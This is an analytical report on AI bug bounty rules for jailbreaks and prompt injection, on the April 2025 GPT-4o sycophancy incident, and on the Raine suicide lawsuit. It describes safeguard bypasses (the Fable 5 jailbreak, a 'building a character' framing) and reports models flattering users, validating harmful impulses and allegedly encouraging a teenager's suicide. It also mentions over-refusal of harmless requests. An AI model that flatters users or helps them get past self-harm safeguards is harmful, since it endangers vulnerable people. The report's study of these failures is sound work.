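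OpenAI's bug bounty does not pay for a jailbreak unless the prompt also has a directly verifiable security impact on a service the bounty covers. OpenAI explains in the rules that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. Someone who gets ChatGPT to say offensive things, explain how to do harm or write malicious code can report it through a separate web form, without payment. OpenAI promises not to pursue researchers who study model behaviour within its rules, which matters because their work can look like an attack.

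The rules also exclude hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They create a problem older bounties didn't have, because a chatbot can make up a secret or the output of a command it never ran on OpenAI's computers, and a researcher may mistake this for a real break-in and report it. ChatGPT does run some code, but in a sealed-off area called a sandbox, so OpenAI asks anyone who believes they have escaped it to send the output of a command that identifies the machine.

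### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI launched a second public programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that carry a real risk of abuse or harm but may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The programme accepts prompt injections in which a stranger's text hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful (OpenAI, 2026). It also accepts cases in which an OpenAI agent does something forbidden on OpenAI's website at scale, or takes another action that could plausibly cause material harm.

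OpenAI's safety bounty programme covers some problems that have little to do with agents, such as ways to extract proprietary information about a model's reasoning or to evade an account ban. Flaws that let users reach data or features beyond their permissions go to the older security bounty. The two bounty teams can pass reports to each other, and they will probably need to do so often. A prompt injection that steals a user's email is a security problem by Lin and colleagues' definition, but OpenAI lists it under safety. The classification affects the reward, since the safety programme pays at most $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

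To qualify for OpenAI's bounty programme, a hijacking by prompt injection must work at least half the time. OpenAI's announcement gives no reason for the threshold, but Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a review of the company's first year of paying for flaws in generative AI, describes a difficulty that probably explains it. The same prompt can produce different answers from the same model, so when Google's staff fail to reproduce a report, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the researcher did, or the fault appears only about once in a hundred attempts.

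Rare faults take many attempts to reproduce. If an injection works on one attempt in a hundred, and attempts are independent, a tester who tries it 20 times has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing it work. The tester would need 299 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once. For an injection that works half the time, five attempts give a 97 per cent chance.

The threshold saves OpenAI's staff time, but it is a poor measure of danger. If an injection works one time in a hundred, an attacker who sends it to 10,000 people whose agents read their email can expect it to work about 100 times. The security bounty might still reward a researcher who could demonstrate the theft, but the attack does not meet the safety programme's published test.

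OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty still excludes general jailbreaks. OpenAI's examples are prompts that make a model use rude language or return information anyone could find with a search engine. The company will consider rewarding flaws outside its listed categories case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

Suppose a software fault stopped ChatGPT from displaying a crisis helpline number to users who mentioned suicide. The fault would meet both conditions, because the path to harm would be short and an engineer could repair the fault and check the repair. A general tendency to agree with deluded users might do more damage, but no single repair would remove it. OpenAI would probably treat a report of this tendency as a request for "general product improvements", which the programme's rules exclude, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking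 down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. The rules also require a flaw that an attacker can abuse to cause material harm. Read strictly, this requirement would exclude the missing helpline number too, unless OpenAI used its discretion.

### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024), from Claude developer Anthropic, offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks, which work across many dangerous questions, in high-risk fields including biological weapons and cybersecurity. The company wanted to find weaknesses in a new set of safeguards before releasing them. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) noted that Anthropic had also signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including a pledge to make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities.

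Anthropic ran another round in May 2025 and has since made the programme permanent. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that screens conversations for dangerous content. The scope has narrowed to biological threats. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful questions and free access to a model with the current safeguards, and pays more when the model's answers are more detailed and accurate. It also uses the programme to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks.

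The fixed questions make it clear when a researcher has succeeded, because a prompt either gets answers to them or does not. "Find a way round the safeguards" would be a task with no agreed finish. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) used a similar test, in which one prompt had to get answers to all ten questions on biological and chemical safety, starting from a clean chat.

A few months earlier, OpenAI had offered no such payment. In a mid-2025 comparison of seven AI developers, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, listed a bounty for universal jailbreaks only at Anthropic. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000, more than six times the maximum under its Safety Bug Bounty, which excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI pays selected people for reports of one dangerous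 kind of jailbreak and sends other reports to an unpaid channel, so the exclusion doesn't mean that it considers jailbreaks unimportant.

These programmes impose stricter secrecy than ordinary security bounties. OpenAI aims to authorise publication within 90 days of receiving a report under its security bounty. Participants in its biology programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement, as must participants in Anthropic's. Anthropic's participants may not publish even a fixed jailbreak without the company's consent. Neither company explains why the secrecy must continue after a fix. One plausible reason is that fixing one version of a jailbreak may leave close variants working, and a published method would help people find them. The secrecy also means that other developers and outside researchers learn less about how the safeguards fail.

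### A jailbreak that took a model offline

Anthropic's newer bounty, for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, followed a dispute over how serious one jailbreak was. The company released the model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round the safeguards and have Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

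Anthropic then gave the demonstration task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it. It said the jailbreak had unlocked only routine defensive work. It explained that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many probably innocent requests as a safety margin, and that the Amazon prompt had unlocked only requests within that margin. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed a letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions. It also reported official concern about Chinese access to Mythos, so the jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the restrictions. The government lifted them on 30 June.

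This account comes from Anthropic, an interested party, but the episode shows the problems that can arise without an agreed scale. Anthropic later published a draft scale with five levels, from informational to critical, each several times more serious than the one below. It adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, scoring stops and the report is rated informational.

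Because jailbreaks are rated against existing tools, the same jailbreak can score differently at different times. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious if no other tool could have found the flaw at the time. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

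### Google's rules and the outside buyers

Google has refused to pay for ordinary jailbreaks since it began rewarding reports about generative AI in October 2023. Its original rules covered prompt injections that change a victim's account without the victim noticing, theft of a confidential model, and extraction of sensitive training data. They excluded jailbreaks and false answers "in your own session". They also excluded using an AI product to do something harmful that was already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer to a dangerous question that was already online.

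A year later, Google had received more than 140 reports about these products and paid over $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties. Google gave three reasons for continuing to refuse jailbreaks. They usually affect only the user's own session, so their effect on users is hard to judge. Google pays only the first person to report a problem, and when two jailbreaks are variations on one idea, it is hard to decide who that was. There may also be an infinite number of jailbreaks, which might make it impossible to block them all. Google accepted that jailbreaks do real damage, and planned grants for selected researchers to study how to rate them and recognise duplicates.

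In October 2025, Google moved these rewards into a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program and kept the exclusion. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend) as out of scope. The programme still pays for reports of attacks that alter a victim's account or leak their data without approval, and prompt injection can do both. These rules are consistent if Google bases rewards on the damage an attack does to someone else, regardless of the technique.

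Google considers a reward programme the wrong format for problems with a model's content and asks users to report them through each product's feedback function, with the model used, the context and other technical details. This route may be faster than a bounty at getting a fault to the people who can retrain the model. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that bonuses can raise the reward for an eligible flaw to $30,000, whereas a jailbreak sent through the feedback function earns nothing from the programme.

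Researchers can still sell jailbreaks elsewhere. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a bounty called 0DIN that covers models from more than a dozen developers. Its *Program Scope* lists rewards of $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails and up to $15,000 for extracting its weights. 0DIN accepts jailbreaks of several GPT-5 and Gemini models, which the developers' own public bounties refuse. For many models, including Anthropic's, it doesn't pay for jailbreaks that produce information about illegal drugs. Contests offer larger sums. The security company Gray Swan put up $300,000 in prizes in October 2026 for jailbreaks of leading companies' models, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

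### What 264 AI vendors accept

The large developers are unusual in having detailed rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that sell products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from lists kept by the market research firm Gartner, then looked for each one's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found some way to report a vulnerability, even if only an email address, at 168 companies, and no reporting channel for the other 96 (36 per cent). Only 48 companies, 18 per cent of the total, mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

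Piao and colleagues then counted how often those policies named a type of flaw as eligible or ineligible.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The counts are so small that if two of the companies that refuse jailbreaks started accepting them, the share accepting them would rise from 27 to 45 per cent. The row for harmful output is also hard to interpret, because it combines offensive or misleading answers with output that creates a technical risk for other software. A company that accepts reports of the technical kind may not accept reports about what a chatbot tells a lonely user.

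Still, the order of the rows fits the rules at OpenAI and Google. Companies readily accept a flaw they can describe as a breach of an ordinary security goal, such as keeping one customer's data from another. They are more reluctant to accept a report that concerns only the model's output. In explaining their exclusions, eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five mentioned problems reproducing the fault. Only two, including OpenAI, said a direct fix was impossible.

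A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it in practice. The coding company Cursor, for instance, had such a policy but still fixed a prompt injection flaw. The study also had no access to private bounty programmes, where OpenAI buys jailbreaks.

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from a public database of AI failures, all involving companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26 per cent of the incidents and misinformation another 15 per cent, but only about 5 per cent of the vendors treated such content problems as reportable flaws. Academic security researchers had similar priorities to the vendors. More than half of the papers in the study's sample dealt with technical attacks such as poisoning training data or copying a model.

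The mismatch is probably real, but the study's methods may exaggerate it. The incident database relies heavily on news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover an offensive chatbot than a data leak that a company quietly fixed. The academic papers came from four security conferences, where technical attacks are the expected subject. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track harmful answers through dedicated reporting channels, but they don't conclude that bounties should cover all of them. Some proposals extend this idea to reporting flaws of every kind.

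### Do the reasons for refusal hold up?

Google's argument about the user's own session works for insults and silly answers, because someone who coaxes a chatbot into swearing at them has harmed nobody. But the argument depends on where the answer's effects occur. A person can obtain working instructions for a biological weapon in their own session, and the victims would be elsewhere. The user can also be the victim. If a distressed person gets round a safeguard and receives advice on self-harm, the result may be fatal even if the damage stays within one session in Google's sense.

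The lack of a discrete fix is a better reason to refuse jailbreaks, although the Fable 5 case weakens it. Within about two weeks of the controls, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. A particular jailbreak can therefore have a testable fix. But the classifier also made the model refuse harmless coding requests more often, and Anthropic still thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A bounty programme that paid for every variation could spend a great deal of money and still not find them all.

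Prompt injection also lacks a complete fix, as the partial repair of EchoLeak showed. Yet OpenAI and Google pay for prompt injections that harm someone, and ten policies in the vendor study accept them. If companies refused jailbreak reports because there is no complete fix, they would refuse prompt injection reports too. The difference seems to be that prompt injection has an identifiable victim whose data or account the company has promised to protect.

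Under its draft scale, Anthropic may raise a jailbreak's severity rating if the jailbreak exploits a basic capability that will take a long time to fix. OpenAI, by contrast, gives the difficulty of repair as a reason not to pay. The two positions are compatible because bounties are meant to get problems fixed, while severity ratings measure danger. A refusal to pay is therefore little evidence of how dangerous a problem is.

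The argument that the information is available elsewhere holds when a prompt only gets a model to repeat a web page. It is weaker when the model collects scattered facts, corrects mistakes and adapts the result to a user's circumstances, because the separate facts may be of little use to a novice. The argument also applies only to a particular answer, not to the jailbreak that produced it. A careful researcher may demonstrate a jailbreak with a harmless question to avoid producing anything dangerous, but the same jailbreak might produce much more harmful answers to other questions.

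Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that breaking a guardrail is itself a security failure, however little the guardrail protects. They said that studying guardrails while models are fairly harmless prepares developers for more capable ones. A bank could sensibly pay someone to break into an empty vault for the same reason, to find out whether the door would hold once there was money inside. Anthropic and OpenAI now pay people to test their guardrails because they think their models may no longer be so harmless.

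The argument is difficult to apply to every jailbreak for two reasons. First, a bank intends its door to keep everyone out, but developers rarely promise that a chatbot will never say anything rude, and they may have intended only a guardrail that works most of the time. CVE rule 4.1.6 recognises a similar limit for imperfect detection. Second, developers sometimes place the guardrail well short of the danger, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's safety margin. A prompt that gets into the margin breaks the guardrail, so calling it a security failure is defensible. But the label doesn't show whether anyone needs to act, and the prompt might score zero on Anthropic's scale.

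Qi and colleagues' argument is most convincing where a developer has said exactly what the guardrail must withstand. The biology bounties do this with a fixed set of questions and a rule for deciding when a jailbreak has succeeded. A developer could write a comparable test for self-harm, with scripted conversations and a list of replies the chatbot must never give, and pay anyone who found a reliable way to make it give one. Clinicians would have to help write the list, since a reply safe for a novelist researching a character may be dangerous for someone in crisis.

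## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: harmful behaviour without an attacker

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its most widely used model, that led it to give harmful answers to people who had only asked for help. A jailbreak, by contrast, requires someone who wants a safeguard to fail. The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company accepted that this behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and over-reliance.

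### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI makes such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the relative weight of each signal shapes the model's behaviour.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment. It gave no results from removing the changes one at a time, so it is unknown how much the thumbs signal contributed.

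Offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good before release. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but the trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These measures captured much the same approval that the training had just rewarded, so a flattering model was likely to do well.

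OpenAI also has experienced staff chat with each new model. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged, although the company had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the staff's impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

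OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It had expected a subtle change and did not announce it, but users noticed. The newsletter The Batch, in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, described the results as laughable and sometimes worrisome, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the model endorsed harmful statements. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring an older version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and blames the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

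Willison (2025) compared the fuller account to a good outage postmortem, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug". OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

### How approval produces agreement

Training can make a model sycophantic even when its code has no defects. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training models on people's preferences.

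Suppose a user states a false belief, and human raters compare two answers from the model, one that agrees and one that corrects the user. Suppose also that the raters choose the one that agrees 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because they find it kinder or share the mistake.

The developer then trains a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score *r* so as to predict the raters' choices. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction is

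P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₀))

where *r*₁ is the score for agreeing and *r*₀ the score for correcting. A probability of 0.6 requires a gap between the scores of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model is working properly at this point, since it has recorded what the raters prefer.

Next, the developer trains the chatbot towards higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β*r*) and rescales the results to add up to one, where β measures how strongly training favours higher scores. If the chatbot originally agreed with the false belief 30 per cent of the time, it will agree 39 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 76 per cent at β = 5. Training can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot without any error in the code.

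The same procedure can reduce sycophancy. If raters chose the correction 60 per cent of the time, the chatbot would agree only about 5 per cent of the time at β = 5. The outcome depends on what raters reward, which Shapira and colleagues measured indirectly. They took factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As they picked the top-scoring answer from larger batches, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest.

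The mathematics assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and OpenAI's reward signals may behave differently from public ones. Still, one of the paper's conjectures closely fits the April update. Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to approve of answers that agree with it. ChatGPT's thumbs buttons collect ratings from the person who wrote the prompt. The researchers don't test the conjecture, but they conclude that sycophancy is "a feature of the preference distribution" and not a failure of the reward model.

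### What sycophancy does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports tests of 11 models, including GPT-4o, and three experiments with 2,405 people. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it over eight turns with one of two chatbots. One affirmed the user's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved of them. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality and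 were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again, so a company that judged the two chatbots by customer satisfaction would have released the sycophantic one.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the comparison was with a disapproving chatbot, so some of the gap may come from criticism lowering people's confidence rather than flattery raising it. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because they had found that people often took neutral answers as approval. Some participants may also have been in the right, in which case their reluctance to apologise was not a mistake. That objection is weaker for the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in disputes that Reddit users had already decided against them. The effects in those experiments were larger.

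Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral chatbot, and followed people for longer, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. The sycophantic group ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to close friends and family. In a separate test with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other party to a conflict more than those who talked to a neutral one. This somewhat supports the suspicion about the disapproving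 chatbot, although blaming someone else is not the same as feeling in the right.

Other evidence suggests that flattery can be fairly harmless when it comes with useful information. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or decided straight away. The ordinary chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but it still moved people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers more accurate on tasks that had a correct one. A more sycophantic version lost much of this benefit but didn't drive people further apart than having no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 per cent had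 predicted that AI would polarise the choices.

The likely explanation is that the chatbot still mentioned things people had overlooked. It may have less to add in a quarrel, where it is given only one side. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also reports that when people had to discover a hidden rule, a popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident but no closer to finding it. Someone who sees only examples that fit a guess will reasonably become surer of it, whether or not it is right.

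Most of these outcomes are errors of judgement or harm to wellbeing, and the measured effects on relationships are modest. None of the experiments shows that sycophancy causes mental illness. Lawsuits allege far worse outcomes, including delusions and deaths.

### How newer models score

Developers now test for some of these problems. In October 2025, OpenAI added test sets for mental health and emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra does better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance in difficult conversations with users under 18. OpenAI lists those results under "model safety" and lists jailbreaks and prompt injection under "robustness", separating the user's dependence from attacks on the model much as this case suggests it should. Resistance to prompt injection from third-party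 text, which is easier to measure than unhealthy reliance, rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent in the same comparison.

In June 2026, Anthropic described sycophancy as "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Each company compared a model with its own earlier one, so the results don't show which company's model is less sycophantic.

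Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found that the average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, with no clear trend over time. Their paper dates from May 2026, before Sonnet 5 and Astra. They also found that people liked the extra-sycophantic version less, which should discourage companies from making chatbots much more sycophantic. But in one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 54.6 per cent of 500 people chose to continue with a sycophantic chatbot over neutral and challenging ones, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. The two results are compatible if users like a lot of agreement, but only up to a point.

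### The four questions

No adversary caused the April incident. Users clicked thumbs-up on answers they liked, and OpenAI chose to use those ratings. The update did not breach confidentiality, integrity or availability, so the CVE rules would exclude it, as they would any other flattering model. The model's advice became unreliable, but this was not a loss of integrity in the security sense, because OpenAI had authorised the change. The update harmed users' interest in honest advice and, for some of them, perhaps their health.

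OpenAI had a discrete fix for the update and applied it in about a day. The Batch identified the faulty version as gpt-4o-2025-04-25, as precisely as a CVE record identifies a faulty release of a program. OpenAI's bug bounty rules state that model safety issues are not discrete bugs that can be directly fixed, which doesn't fit this case. The absence of a fix therefore cannot define behavioural flaws, since they can have one, and a security flaw such as prompt injection can lack a complete one.

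The rollback removed the sudden increase in sycophancy, but not the tendency that GPT-4o had before. To reduce that tendency, a developer has to change the training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the raters' preference and return the chatbot to agreeing 30 per cent of the time. However, unwarranted agreement is hard to recognise, especially when the user only hints at the belief. The rollback also depended on OpenAI running the model on its own servers. If people had downloaded the model, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have made anyone switch.

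Keeping the flattery secret would have protected nobody. A user who knew about it could have discounted it or asked someone else. Public complaints probably shortened the incident, and OpenAI concluded that it should have said more about the update and its limitations.

### Could an attacker exploit sycophancy?

An attacker could use sycophancy, but whether that makes it a security problem depends on what the attacker uses it for.

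Suppose a fraudster persuades a victim to ask a chatbot about a worthless investment, in words that invite agreement, and the chatbot agrees. The fraudster has exploited the model's tendency to agree and the victim has lost money, but the system's data and functions are intact. This is fraud committed with the help of a chatbot, and the CVE definition doesn't cover it. If the fraudster had instead used thousands of fake accounts to give a thumbs-up to praise for the investment, and OpenAI had trained on those votes, that would be an attack on integrity, as planting documents in the training data would be.

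Sycophancy could also help someone break into a system. For example, an AI customer service agent with access to every account might give in to a caller who insists he is the account holder's husband, and tell him her address. The product then has a vulnerability, just as it would if a jailbreak opened other customers' accounts, and the agent's readiness to agree is part of the cause. Retraining the model to be less agreeable would help, but it would be more dependable to stop the agent from opening any account until separate software has checked the caller's identity.

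A bank clerk who agrees with every customer presents the same two problems. The clerk will give many customers poor advice, and may one day hand a stranger somebody else's money. The bank's security staff should deal with the stranger, but would not normally be responsible for the advice. After the April update, GPT-4o gave poor advice to a very large number of people, and OpenAI's accounts of the update describe no one using it to gain access to anything else.

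## Suicide and delusion in chatbot conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with GPT-4o. OpenAI began releasing its flattering update to that model 13 days later, so the update cannot explain his death. In August 2025 his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the model was already dangerous. The case is about who is responsible when the person who gets round a chatbot's safeguards is also the person harmed.

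### Raine v. OpenAI

Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about suicidal thoughts. According to Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from the family's side, ChatGPT validated and encouraged those thoughts and helped him plan his death. The family also alleges that it discouraged him from telling his parents and offered to write a suicide note. In their complaint, they say OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm and allege that the company did nothing about them. The family argues that OpenAI could have blocked such conversations because it already blocks requests for copyrighted material. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists the claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

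In November 2025, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had not caused the death. Its lawyers wrote that Raine had described years of suicidal thoughts that began before he used ChatGPT (Carrier Management, 2025). They said he had also told ChatGPT that people ignored him when he asked for help, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). Its terms require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm. OpenAI added that Raine had got round its warnings, in part by claiming he was "building a character" (Newser, *Parents Suing Over Teen's Suicide*).

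The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this reply "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". In a fuller statement quoted in Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, he said OpenAI had twice changed its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave, to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm. He also said the company had no explanation for ChatGPT's replies in the last hours of Raine's life.

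Much of what each side says could be true, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and, in other replies, make a person less likely to call it. OpenAI says the complaint quotes the chats selectively, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In a December 2025 update to *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI reported that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed. Even a complete record of what ChatGPT wrote would not show what Raine would have done without it.

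As of December 2026, no court has found that ChatGPT caused or contributed to Raine's death. In February, a judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The coordination order from San Francisco Superior Court (2026) includes his case. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases and approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August.

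By 1 December there were 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would free it from the stricter standards of product liability. The families say design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy before safety, are product defects. In an earlier case over another company's chatbot, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court let the design claims proceed but left the product question open, and the parties settled before a ruling on the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

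### When a person in crisis says it is for a story

OpenAI's account of how Raine got past the warnings resembles a common jailbreak, in which someone asks for forbidden information as part of a novel. The user's reason for wanting the answer does not affect whether an input is a jailbreak. If ChatGPT should have refused Raine's requests but answered them because of a false claim about a character, that claim was a jailbreak.

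But people also ask for fiction about suicide in ordinary use. Novelists write about it, and a chatbot that refused every such request would be of little use to them. If OpenAI's rules allow ChatGPT to answer requests made for a story, a user who falsely claims to be writing one has not bypassed a safeguard. Hill (2025), in the New York Times article *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In*, reported that Raine got the idea of making this claim from ChatGPT, which had told him it could provide information about suicide for writing or world-building.

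Foreseeable use can include jailbreaks as well as honest requests. The ISO/IEC guide's "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers the predictable behaviour of children. People often hide suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear of what others will do, and developers can easily predict that a teenager who gets a helpline number in reply to a direct question will try an indirect one. By early 2025, users had been getting round ChatGPT's safeguards with invented stories for about two years.

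Calling the request a jailbreak therefore does not settle who is responsible. If the courts treat ChatGPT as a product, OpenAI would have to prove, under California's standard jury instructions, that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable. OpenAI's terms of service could count against it on this point, because forbidding a use suggests that the company had thought of it.

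Security engineers treat any user as a possible adversary, so they give little weight to an unverified claim that a question is about a fictional character. Product safety engineers start with the person who could be hurt. Both would probably have distrusted the claim in Raine's case, because he had already talked about his own suicidal thoughts, but they would have wanted different responses. A system should refuse an attacker's request, reveal little about its reasons and perhaps close the account. A person in danger may need the conversation to continue, with a clear explanation of why ChatGPT will not answer and who could help. Closing the account would protect the safeguard but might leave that person more isolated.

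A toddler who opens a child-resistant pill bottle has defeated a safeguard, but nobody treats the child as an attacker. American product-safety rules require makers to test the packaging on panels of young children, at least 80 per cent of whom must still fail to open it after a demonstration. At least 90 per cent of a panel of older adults must be able to open it. A developer that tested a chatbot on scripted conversations about self-harm could similarly publish separate failure rates for teenagers who hide their distress and novelists who are not in distress.

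*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI on the same day in October 2026. The states say OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and they use the ease of bypassing some guardrails as an argument against the company. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's own *Model Spec* (2025) lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" among the company's goals.

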